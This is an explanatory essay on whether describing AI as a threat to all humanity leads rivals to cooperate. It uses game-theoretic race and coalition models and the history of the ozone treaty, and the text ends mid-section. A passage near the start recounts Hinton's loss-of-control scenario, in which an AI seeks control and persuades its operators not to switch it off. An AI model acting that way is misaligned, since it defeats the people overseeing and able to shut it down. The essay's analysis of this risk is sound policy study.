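# Does describing AI as a threat to all humanity lead states to cooperate?

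## The claim and how it can be tested

Shared-threat framing means describing a danger as a threat to all of humanity in order to win support for joint action. Scientists, campaigners and some officials describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in this way. Many of them also predict that rivals such as the United States and China would cooperate to limit AI if governments saw it as a danger to everyone. This causal claim can be true or false whatever the size of the danger, because rivals may fail to cooperate against a real danger or may cooperate against one that they overrate.

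### Who makes the claim

The claim's best-known proponent is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize. He left Google in May 2023 and began warning publicly about AI. That month he told a conference that "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat", so everyone ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. But he already had doubts about cooperation. He told CNN that although an AI takeover would resemble nuclear war, in which all sides lose, he had not signed a petition for a pause because people in China would not stop if Americans did. He added that compliance is "very hard to verify", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023).

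By July 2025, when he spoke in Shanghai, Hinton was making a narrower claim. According to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he expected little cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, but thought states could work together to keep AI from taking over, much as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear non-proliferation. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

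Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), puts more weight on perception. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he wrote that a "shared perception of threat may be sufficient" to start talks between powers that compete in most other things, and he listed the thinning of the ozone layer among the dangers that very different states had already tackled together. Campaigners cite the same precedent. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, devoted a podcast episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The episode's description reads "Humanity rallied together to solve the problem," and co-host Tristan Harris offered the treaty as "kind of a blueprint" for AI. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the protest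 group PauseAI, puts the protocol first in a list of agreements meant to show that an AI treaty is possible.

Among officials, Senator Bernie Sanders has linked the two parts of the claim in the title of his office's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. In April 2026 he brought Chinese and American academics together on a panel at the Capitol. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) took the panel as a reason for cautious hope.

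These people make different claims. Greminger's sentence is about getting rivals to talk, which falls far short of getting them to agree on limits. The campaigners who have drafted treaties ask for more and rely less on perception alone. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a text that governments could adopt "if they recognized the dangers", which makes recognition a precondition. In its preamble, the signatories would also acknowledge that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify compliance. The claim therefore has a strong version, in which seeing the threat is enough for states to cooperate, and a weaker one, in which seeing it is necessary or merely helps.

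### The danger in question

Many harms from AI, such as fraud, fall on some people and profit others. The claim concerns a different kind of harm, which specialists call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large scientific assessment, treats this as a hypothesis in which at least one AI system comes to operate beyond anyone's control. Regaining control could be very costly, according to ASIS International's summary.

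Hinton describes how this might happen. People give a system a goal and let it choose intermediate goals. The system seeks more control because that helps with almost any goal. If it is also much more intelligent than its operators, it can talk them out of switching it off. He compares the situation to raising a tiger cub, which is safe only if the owner can be sure that the grown animal will not attack. He calls the danger common to all because the argument applies whichever country built the system.

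Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Hinton has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that Bengio and colleagues had found too little evidence to determine when or how systems might become capable of it. The term "loss of control" is also loosely defined. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some definitions include failures already happening, while others cover only far more advanced machines. Two governments could therefore both say they are worried about loss of control and mean quite different things.

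### Frames

The communication scholar Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame a subject is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. He illustrated its power with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

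The outcomes were identical in both versions, so this is a clear case of framing. The claim about AI is harder to test, because a leader who hears Hinton may learn something new about the technology as well as hear it described in a new way. If the new information changes the leader's mind, that isn't evidence that the description did. Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because they interpret it through beliefs they already hold. Heads of government hold many such beliefs and have advisers who press the opposite frame on them.

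For AI, the opposite frame is national security, which presents the same danger or technology as a matter of one state's safety or advantage over its rivals. A sentence with neither framing might be "American and Chinese companies are building AI systems that may soon outperform people at most tasks." A shared-threat version might be "American and Chinese companies are building AI systems that could escape human control and endanger people everywhere, so both governments should agree on limits." A national-security version might be "Chinese companies are building AI systems that could give Beijing a decisive lead, so America must get there first." Both framings are easy to find in public statements. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," scientists and executives said in a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety. "Whoever wins that race, is probably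 going to win, period," President Trump told reporters in July 2026.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts and found that the two framings tend to come from different groups. Scientific and technical organisations mostly wrote about threats to humanity. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in a single report. The sample is small and entirely American, so it cannot show how Chinese officials talk about AI. The two framings are also not always opposed. For example, a state that requires its developers to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, purely for its own safety, also protects its neighbours.

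### Securitization

In political science, securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. *Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018) gives the example of France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. President Hollande told the French public that an army of jihadists threatened France, "a country of liberty", and the public accepted exceptional measures that included a state of emergency. If the public had refused, the attempt would have failed, and the speech would have remained what the theory calls a securitising move. By that standard, an open letter from scientists warning about AI remains a securitising move until the people with power over AI accept the warning.

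Describing AI as a threat to all humanity is an example of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, introduced the idea and expected it to be difficult, because states easily cast one another as threats while someone speaking for all humanity struggles to find an audience. There is no world government to persuade, and the closest substitute is the leaders of the great powers, who each also answer to a public at home. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, centred his doctoral thesis on this problem. In its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common threat. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*,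 claim that no attempt over nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded.

### From words to behaviour

The claim holds in full only if five things happen in order: someone describes AI as a threat to all humanity, leaders believe it, the belief changes what they want, rivals reach an agreement, and the agreement changes what states and companies do. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so the chance of getting through them all falls with every step. If, for illustration, each of the four steps after the first had a 70 percent chance of happening given the one before, the description would lead to changed behaviour about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

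The claim can fail at the first step, because leaders may call AI a threat to humanity when it is useful to say so, whether or not they believe it. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks "why can't even survival unite humanity?" and answers that defining AI risk has itself become a field of competition. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" flatters Silicon Valley, while Chinese talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong offers no systematic evidence for this interpretation, but a negotiator who shares the suspicion will discount whatever the other side says about a threat to humanity. Each side also has to know that the other believes in the threat. Harris has spoken of a state in which "everyone knows that everyone else knows" there is a problem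 ahead. A leader who is privately convinced but doubts that the rival is convinced has little reason to hold back.

The Center for Humane Technology hopes that clarity of this kind will move people to act, but leaders who become convinced that AI is immensely dangerous may conclude that only their own country can be trusted with it, and speed up its development. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme case in which a state strikes a rival's data centres before the rival can finish a decisive system. Even leaders who want restraint may fail to agree on it, for the reason Hinton gave CNN. States can also sign an agreement and then evade it, or sign one that requires only what they already planned to do.

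Leaders may also act because voters are frightened, whatever the leaders themselves believe. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who helped to explain the ozone hole, told Harris in the Your Undivided Attention podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* that she was unsure anything would have happened if the American public had not turned away from spray cans.

### Degrees of cooperation

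Whether the claim looks true depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. States give up far more by banning the training of large models than by issuing a communiqué, so evidence that shared-threat language leads to communiqués is only weak evidence that it leads to bans. The scale below separates the two.

| Degree | What it requires | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Governments endorse the same text without promising any particular act | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the international nature of AI risks |
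| Regular talks | Officials meet on a schedule or keep a standing channel open | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Specific commitment | Each party promises something precise enough that a breach would be recognisable | A promise not to train AI systems with more than 10²⁴ computing operations |
| Verified limit | Parties can also find out whether the others are keeping the promise | The same promise, with checks on declared data centres and a means of detecting secret ones |
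| Measured change in behaviour | Data show the parties doing less of the dangerous thing than they otherwise would | The fall in emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals after 1987, so far as the treaty caused it |

The figure of 10²⁴ operations comes from the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which quotes Hinton's "same boat" remark in its introduction. States do not have to move up the scale in order. Some gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the ban, so behaviour can change before a treaty is agreed.

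### The rival explanation

That sequence suggests another explanation, that states make agreements because of their interests and the language accompanies them. Governments that already stand to gain from a limit will describe it as a service to humanity, so the preamble will look the same whether or not the language helped produce the agreement. Some people who hold the claim come close to this view. Hinton speaks of aligned interests, and Greminger writes that cooperation is possible "when states see a self-interest in working together". Solomon, invited to present the ozone treaty as a model for AI, spoke at length about American companies losing market share, the availability of other chemicals and payments to developing countries. She thought AI companies would be looking at the enormous amounts of money to be made.

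A defender of the claim can reply that interests depend on beliefs. A government has an interest in limiting AI if it expects to lose control of the technology, but not if it thinks AI will make it rich and safe. This is fair, but it attributes the effect to belief in the danger, and leaves open whether describing the danger as a threat to all humanity adds anything to describing it as a threat to the nation. Separating the effect of language from that of interests requires cases in which the language stays the same while interests differ, or experiments that change the description while keeping the payoffs fixed.

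Three conditions may matter more than whether AI is described as a threat to all humanity. The first is whether gains and losses are distributed so that each party, and the powerful groups within it, would be better off with an agreement than without one. The second is whether a state that holds back can verify that its rival is holding back too. The third is the number of key actors, meaning the states or firms that must take part for an agreement to reduce the danger, because each additional one adds a bargain that has to succeed. PauseAI (2024) concedes that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not pause.

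Different kinds of evidence test different steps between describing AI as a threat and getting states to cooperate. Formal theory can show how rational rivals would act given certain payoffs, but not which payoffs governments actually face. The ozone and climate treaties involved similar language and had unequal results, although the two problems differ in many other ways. Nuclear and biological weapons provide cases where the parties were military rivals, as they are over AI. Laboratory games let researchers fix the payoffs exactly and observe behaviour, but the players are volunteers playing for small sums of money rather than states. Survey experiments best isolate the effect of the description because they assign the wording at random, but they measure individuals' opinions, not whether states reach an agreement. The record of AI diplomacy covers the right actors and technology, but it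 can't show how the same governments would have negotiated without the language. Studies of who would gain from limits, and of how inspectors could check them, can show whether leaders who already want an agreement could reach one.

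## What theory predicts when rivals face a common danger

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether rivals would agree on limits if their leaders believed in the danger.

### Two states and one danger

Suppose two states can each restrain their AI development or race. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 5. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets −4, because the racing state gains a lead it can use against its rival. Racing also risks a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 100, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. The table gives each state's payoff after subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe.

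| Outcome | Lower estimate (p = 0.02, q = 0.03) | Higher estimate (p = 0.05, q = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races: the racer | 6 | 3 |
| One races: the other state | −6 | −9 |
| Both race | −1 each | −4 each |

Under the lower estimate, a state gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets −1 by racing and −6 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get −1 when they could have had 5. They do this even though both know about the danger and agree on its size. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

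With the higher estimate, racing against a restrained rival brings only 3, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because −4 is better than −9. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

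Whether states restrain or race depends on what each expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability x, its expected payoff is 5x − 9(1 − x) from restraint and 3x − 4(1 − x) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when x is 5/7 or more, so a state restrains only if it is at least about 71 percent confident that its rival will too.

Belief in the danger can therefore change the game so that rivals do not always race, but only if both states hold it. Suppose only one state adopts the higher estimate. Its rival still races whatever the worried state does. Knowing this, the worried state races too, because it would get −4 by racing and −9 by holding back. The outcome is the same as if neither had been worried.

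Both sides may race even if both are worried. Suppose each is only 70 percent sure that the other holds the higher estimate. An unworried rival would certainly race, so each side can put the chance that the other holds back at no more than 70 percent, just under the threshold. So it matters that, in Harris's phrase, everyone knows that everyone else knows.

Public warnings might supply some of the missing confidence, since a leader who calls AI a danger to everyone gives the rival some evidence of believing it. But the evidence is weak, because a state that means to race also has reason to issue the warning. On either estimate, its payoff is 7 higher if its rival restrains itself (6 instead of −1, or 3 instead of −4). To be believed, a leader has to do something that a racing state would be reluctant to do, such as cancelling a large training run.

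### How much danger one more racer adds

In the example, one racer already creates a 5 percent risk and the second adds only one percentage point. If the second racer instead raised the risk from 5 to 12 percent, restraint would be better whatever the rival did, because a state facing a racing rival would get −10 by racing and −9 by restraining. A self-interested state's choice depends on how much danger its own programme adds, which may be small even when the total danger is enormous.

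*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems that improve themselves. If each side's programme adds its own risk, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a large enough one makes racing a bad idea even for a state that considers only itself. If one programme creates the whole risk and a second adds none, the same large risk produces a stag hunt. The paper suggests that the truth probably lies between these extremes.

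In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist Tan (2025) builds a more pessimistic theory on the second case. The paper models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins winner and loser alike. The loss from ruin appears in both players' payoffs whichever of them deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The two-state example shows the same effect if q equals p. Against a racing rival, a state gets 2 − 100p by racing and −4 − 100p by restraining, so racing is better by 6 however likely the catastrophe is. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the players' rule for deploying stays the same while the expected value of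 deploying falls.

This result depends on treating the rival's decision to race as settled. On that assumption, shared-threat framing could persuade every leader completely and change nothing. If neither state in the example has yet committed itself, a larger shared danger does help, because each state then needs less confidence that the other will show restraint. With p and q both at 5 percent, a state restrains itself if it is 75 percent confident that its rival will too. With both at 50 percent, 11 percent confidence is enough. Tan draws a similar contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which the players choose before the race begins and joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

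The United States and China are not clearly in either position. Their companies are already competing, but each government could still notice if the other slowed down, and respond to it. Even on Tan's assumptions, changing the payoffs offers ways out. Whoever deploys an unsafe system could be made legally liable, or the winner could be required to share the prize. Neither measure requires anyone to see the danger as greater than they already do.

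### Models of the AI race

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current rivalry. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

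When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the probability of disaster with n teams and enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ at 1, two teams with full enmity run a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five run an 80 percent risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, their risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust and merging projects would make the race safer, although adding teams sometimes reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability.

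Shared-threat framing could work here by reducing enmity, if leaders who believed they faced a common danger became less troubled by a rival's success. But leaders could come to fear AI without fearing China any less, and only their fear of China appears in the formula.

Surprisingly, the risk in the model rises from 50 to 67 percent if two hostile teams each learn their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. Checking whether rivals keep a promise provides a different kind of information, so this result is not a reason to avoid it, though inspectors may learn secrets about capability while they check.

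In this model, a disaster is never more than slightly worse than losing to a hated rival, so the danger is unlikely to outweigh the rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. In the paper's model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The most important quantity is C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely.

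The paper's formulas give exact thresholds for C. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Both race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Values in between produce an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of "Trust", where each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A leader who thought the harm from losing control would be five times the benefit of winning would therefore still race against a racing rival.

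Unequal capability changes the thresholds. Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both behaved alike. It then pauses once C reaches about 1, even if the other state races. The weaker state joins the pause only when C reaches about 3.7, and between those values it races to overtake its paused rival. In this model, then, the weaker state needs more persuading. But that result depends on the pause being temporary. One state still wins after a joint pause, but does so safely, and the leading state keeps its nine chances in ten. It gives up little by pausing because it expects to win the prize later. A permanent ban would remove the prize, and the leading state might then be harder to persuade than the weaker one.

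Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising, citing open letters from scientists, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show how any government compares the harm from losing control with the value of winning, which is what the thresholds measure.

### When many must take part

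Most theory about cooperation among many states comes from environmental economics. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to stay in and outsiders do not want to join. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, put this idea into a simple linear model, in which a country that makes one unit of effort pays a cost, c, and every country, including itself, receives a benefit, b.

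Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that acts gives up c = 10 and provides a benefit of b = 4 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone would get 4 − 10 = −6, so none does. Two acting together would each get 8 − 10 = −2. Three would each get 12 − 10 = 2, which makes an agreement worthwhile. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop, and the payoff of the country that left would drop from 2 to 0. A fourth country doesn't join, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The stable coalition therefore has three members, and in general its size is the smallest whole number greater than c/b. If all ten countries took part, each would get 40 − 10 = 30.

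In this model, states cooperate least when they have most to gain from cooperating. If acting costs a country 149 and gives each country, itself included, a benefit of 1, then 150 countries can sustain an agreement among all of them, but each gains only 1 from it. At the other extreme, if a country's own benefit from acting exceeds its cost, it acts alone and needs no treaty. Barrett thinks industrial countries were in this position over the ozone layer.

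Actual environmental agreements have more members than the model suggests, averaging 25 countries according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This may count against the model, or many agreements may require little more than their members already planned to do.

Trade penalties and side payments can enlarge a coalition without changing anyone's view of the danger. In the example, a fourth country gets 12 by staying outside the coalition of three and would get 6 by joining, so a trade penalty worth more than 6 would bring it in. A side payment of money, technology or some other benefit could also persuade it to join. Its effort would bring the three existing members a total of 12, enough to compensate it for the 6 it would lose. But a country that expects to be compensated has a reason not to join for free, and a threat to stop trading works only if the members would carry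 it out even though they would lose from it too. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that adding international trade to the basic model can itself make stable coalitions larger, but larger coalitions help only if they also cut emissions by more.

Cooperation is easier to sustain with fewer key actors because each one's departure matters more. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, since if either left, the agreement would end and the country that left would have nobody to free-ride on. In a large group, the remaining members would often rather keep an agreement that still benefits them than abandon it to punish a country that leaves, and a country considering leaving can anticipate this.

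The number of actors may matter even more for loss of control over AI than it does in Barrett's model, where each country adds a little protection, as it would by cutting emissions. If a single unrestrained developer could cause the catastrophe, restraint by three states out of ten would protect nobody, and every key actor would have to take part. Suppose the payoffs in the two-state example carried over to a larger group, so that a state still needed to be 71 percent confident that all its rivals would show restraint. With four rivals who decide independently, it would have to be 92 percent confident in each of them, and with nine rivals, 96 percent.

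### Agreeing on the terms

The discussion so far has treated restraint as a single option, but a real agreement has terms, and states may disagree about them. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued, from a study of global communications, that states disagree more often over which mutually beneficial arrangement to adopt than over cheating. Roussel and colleagues give an example of this kind of problem, though for a different purpose: two friends have different favourite coffee shops, but each would rather go to the other's favourite together than to their own alone. They may disagree about which shop to choose, but once they have chosen, neither has a reason to cheat. In Krasner's account, the more powerful friend would usually get their way.

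A limit on AI would involve many such choices. For instance, a ceiling on computing power that let each country keep what it has would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling, set low enough, would let China catch up. Both governments might prefer either arrangement to an unrestricted race and still fail to agree because of distributional conflict, which is disagreement over how to divide the burdens and gains.

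Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states face both Krasner's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, because they must first bargain over which deal to make and then enforce it. In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both lose the benefits of cooperation until one does. They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to cheat but knows that the other will stop cooperating when it finds out.

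Enforcement is easier when states care more about the future, because they then have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. It is also easier when they detect cheating quickly. In the model, enforcement depends on the rate at which leaders discount the future multiplied by the time it takes to detect a breach, so halving the detection time offsets a doubled discount rate.

But caring about the future makes the bargaining harder. If a deal will last for decades, a better version of it is worth a long wait. Fearon gives an example in which the preferred deal is worth 20 percent more than the other and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they take an average of one year to agree. If they discount the future by only 2 percent a year, his formula gives an average of five years. Scientists who warn about AI often ask leaders to take a longer view,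 and some want limits on AI to be permanent. If they succeed, an agreement may be harder to reach, even though it may be easier to keep once made.

Fearon thought the early Cold War fitted this pattern better than it fitted a simple prisoner's dilemma. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. He accepted that an arms race was costly, but he expected the Soviets to give in first. Leaders who believe they are winning the AI race could reason the same way about a shared danger, if they think their rival will give in before the danger arrives.

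States are also unlikely to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce. They may instead sign something vague for political purposes, or only discuss how monitoring might work. Fearon's argument is therefore a reason to expect joint statements about AI but few specific commitments, even from governments that sincerely fear it. It is also a reason not to study only the negotiations that took place, since most of those will concern problems where states already thought they could catch cheating.

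In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes terms that would ease some of these difficulties. The first limits would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation would then specify when states could safely relax them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. By Fearon's reasoning, a shorter commitment should speed agreement because less is at stake in the initial bargain. But Finke concedes that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the period preparing to speed up.

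Finke also suggests that governments with a stronger belief in the danger would care less about preserving sovereignty, as when fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspectors. If so, shared-threat framing would widen the range of deals that leaders could accept. But Finke assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s, so the paper offers no evidence on whether they will.

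### Relative gains

A state may also refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal would benefit its rival more. Joseph Grieco made this problem central to the study of cooperation in the late 1980s. Critics such as Duncan Snidal asked why states could not divide the gains in a way that preserved the balance between them. Fearon answered that relative gains block agreement only under strict conditions. The rival cannot convincingly promise not to use its new strength later, and the states cannot find a division that leaves their relative power unchanged. He saw little evidence of these conditions in Grieco's main case, trade talks between the United States and the European Community, where neither side seems to have feared that the other would use its gains to make military threats.

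The problem is more likely to arise with AI, because the capability that an agreement would limit is a possible source of military power. The threat of retaliation, the usual means of enforcement, is also weaker, because a state that secretly built a decisive system might leave its rival unable to retaliate. Dividing the gains evenly is harder too, since nobody knows how much military strength a given amount of computing power will provide.

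Believing in a shared danger only partly reduces these worries. A leader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent also thinks there is a 95 percent chance that relative power will matter as much as ever.

### Uncertainty and unequal capacity

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to new technologies in general. When a technology is young, states are unsure what it will do and differ greatly in their ability to develop it, so they struggle to agree on strong common rules. Uncertainty falls over time, but by then industries and earlier rules are established, and governments have less incentive to change those rules. The rules tend to become more binding without changing much in substance. The article uses nuclear power and synthetic biology as examples.

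In the race models, by contrast, uncertainty makes things safer. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence cuts the two thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to win the race. The two results differ because they concern different decisions. A state that isn't sure racing will win has less reason to race, but if it is also unsure what it would lose under a rule, or whom the rule would favour, it has less reason to sign. A government in both positions might slow down voluntarily while refusing to promise anything.

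### What the models assume

The conclusions of all these models depend on the payoffs the modeler chooses. If the catastrophe in the two-state example were a loss of 50 instead of 100, the higher estimate would again produce a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows what payoffs a president or a general secretary would assign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as being as undesirable as nuclear war or takeover by AI, but says this is probably unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. A more realistic ranking could make racing more tempting.

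The models also simplify the decision-makers. Barrett assumes that all countries are identical. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor, but acknowledge that the ruling party in the United States also has to win an election every four years. A president who accepted their whole argument could still prefer to race if voters would punish a pause sooner than they would notice a reduced risk.

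More important for the claim about AI, these models all begin after the players have formed their beliefs. None includes a scientist who issues a warning or a leader who decides whether to accept it, so they cannot show that shared-threat framing would produce the belief that changes the game. They also give no special role to humanity. In the two-state example, the loss of 100 from a catastrophe is each state's own, so a leader who accepts the higher estimate and thinks only of national survival will choose exactly as a leader who fears for everyone. The threat to humanity would have a separate effect only if leaders also counted the deaths of foreigners as a loss.

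## The ozone treaty: what moved governments

Campaigners present the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a model for AI, and it did reach the highest degree of cooperation, a measured change in behaviour. Its parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Ozone loss threatened people everywhere, and politicians said so. But when American officials estimated the value of a treaty, most of the benefit they counted came from preventing skin cancer among Americans. The order of events helps show what moved governments, because only earlier events can explain a government's change of position.

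### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers first used in refrigerators, because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous, and later used mainly as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift slowly up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, because it emerges from each cycle of reactions unchanged.

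The science came first, and the health risk was already clear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier. One 1971 estimate was that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

Americans responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half within a few years. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1978 the agency banned CFC propellants in all but essential products, and American production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. This was a large cut because the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

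All of this happened before anyone had seen the ozone layer thinning. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, also says that Congress acted without evidence of lower ozone concentrations, higher ultraviolet radiation or actual harm. Alarm therefore had more influence at this step than at any later one. Sunstein thinks people responded partly because skin cancer and the loss of the earth's "protective shield" are easy to picture, and partly because giving up spray cans took almost no sacrifice. We can't tell from this episode which mattered more. Skin cancer is also a personal danger, so people may have given up spray cans out of fear for themselves rather than for humanity.

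### The same warnings in Europe

European governments had access to the same science and did very little. Most adopted voluntary codes without regulation. Companies warned that controls would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. CFC exports earned Britain much foreign currency, and one of the world's largest producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had great influence over British policy. As American emissions fell, Europe became the largest source.

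The comparison between the United States and Europe does not show clearly that interests mattered more than warnings. The warnings were the same in both places, but interests were not the only difference, because the European public also cared much less about ozone than the American public did.

American policy then stalled as well. Ronald Reagan's administration, elected in 1980, was sceptical of new restrictions. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks even said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols in 1977. The government changed course in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFC propellants, which would have cost Americans little or nothing because they had already banned them. The talks remained deadlocked through 1984, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to do research and share information but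 set no limits on CFCs.

In 1985 American negotiators tried something closer to shared-threat framing. They stressed a new theory that ozone concentrations might suddenly collapse, with catastrophic results, and argued that governments should act at once because of this worst case. This was a much more alarming description of the danger, but European interests had not changed, and European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" and continued to reject controls.

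The test is imperfect, because the Europeans may have been rejecting an unproven theory rather than the way the Americans described it. They also had a reason to distrust the Americans. The United States had already absorbed the costs of banning CFC propellants, so its warning could look like an attempt to impose the same costs on Britain, a competitor.

### The hole and the substitutes

Later in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. The region of thin ozone, which became known as the ozone hole, had grown to the size of the United States. According to Sunstein, the vividness of this discovery played a significant part in transforming the negotiations. The discovery supplied both alarming evidence and a memorable image, so their effects can't be separated.

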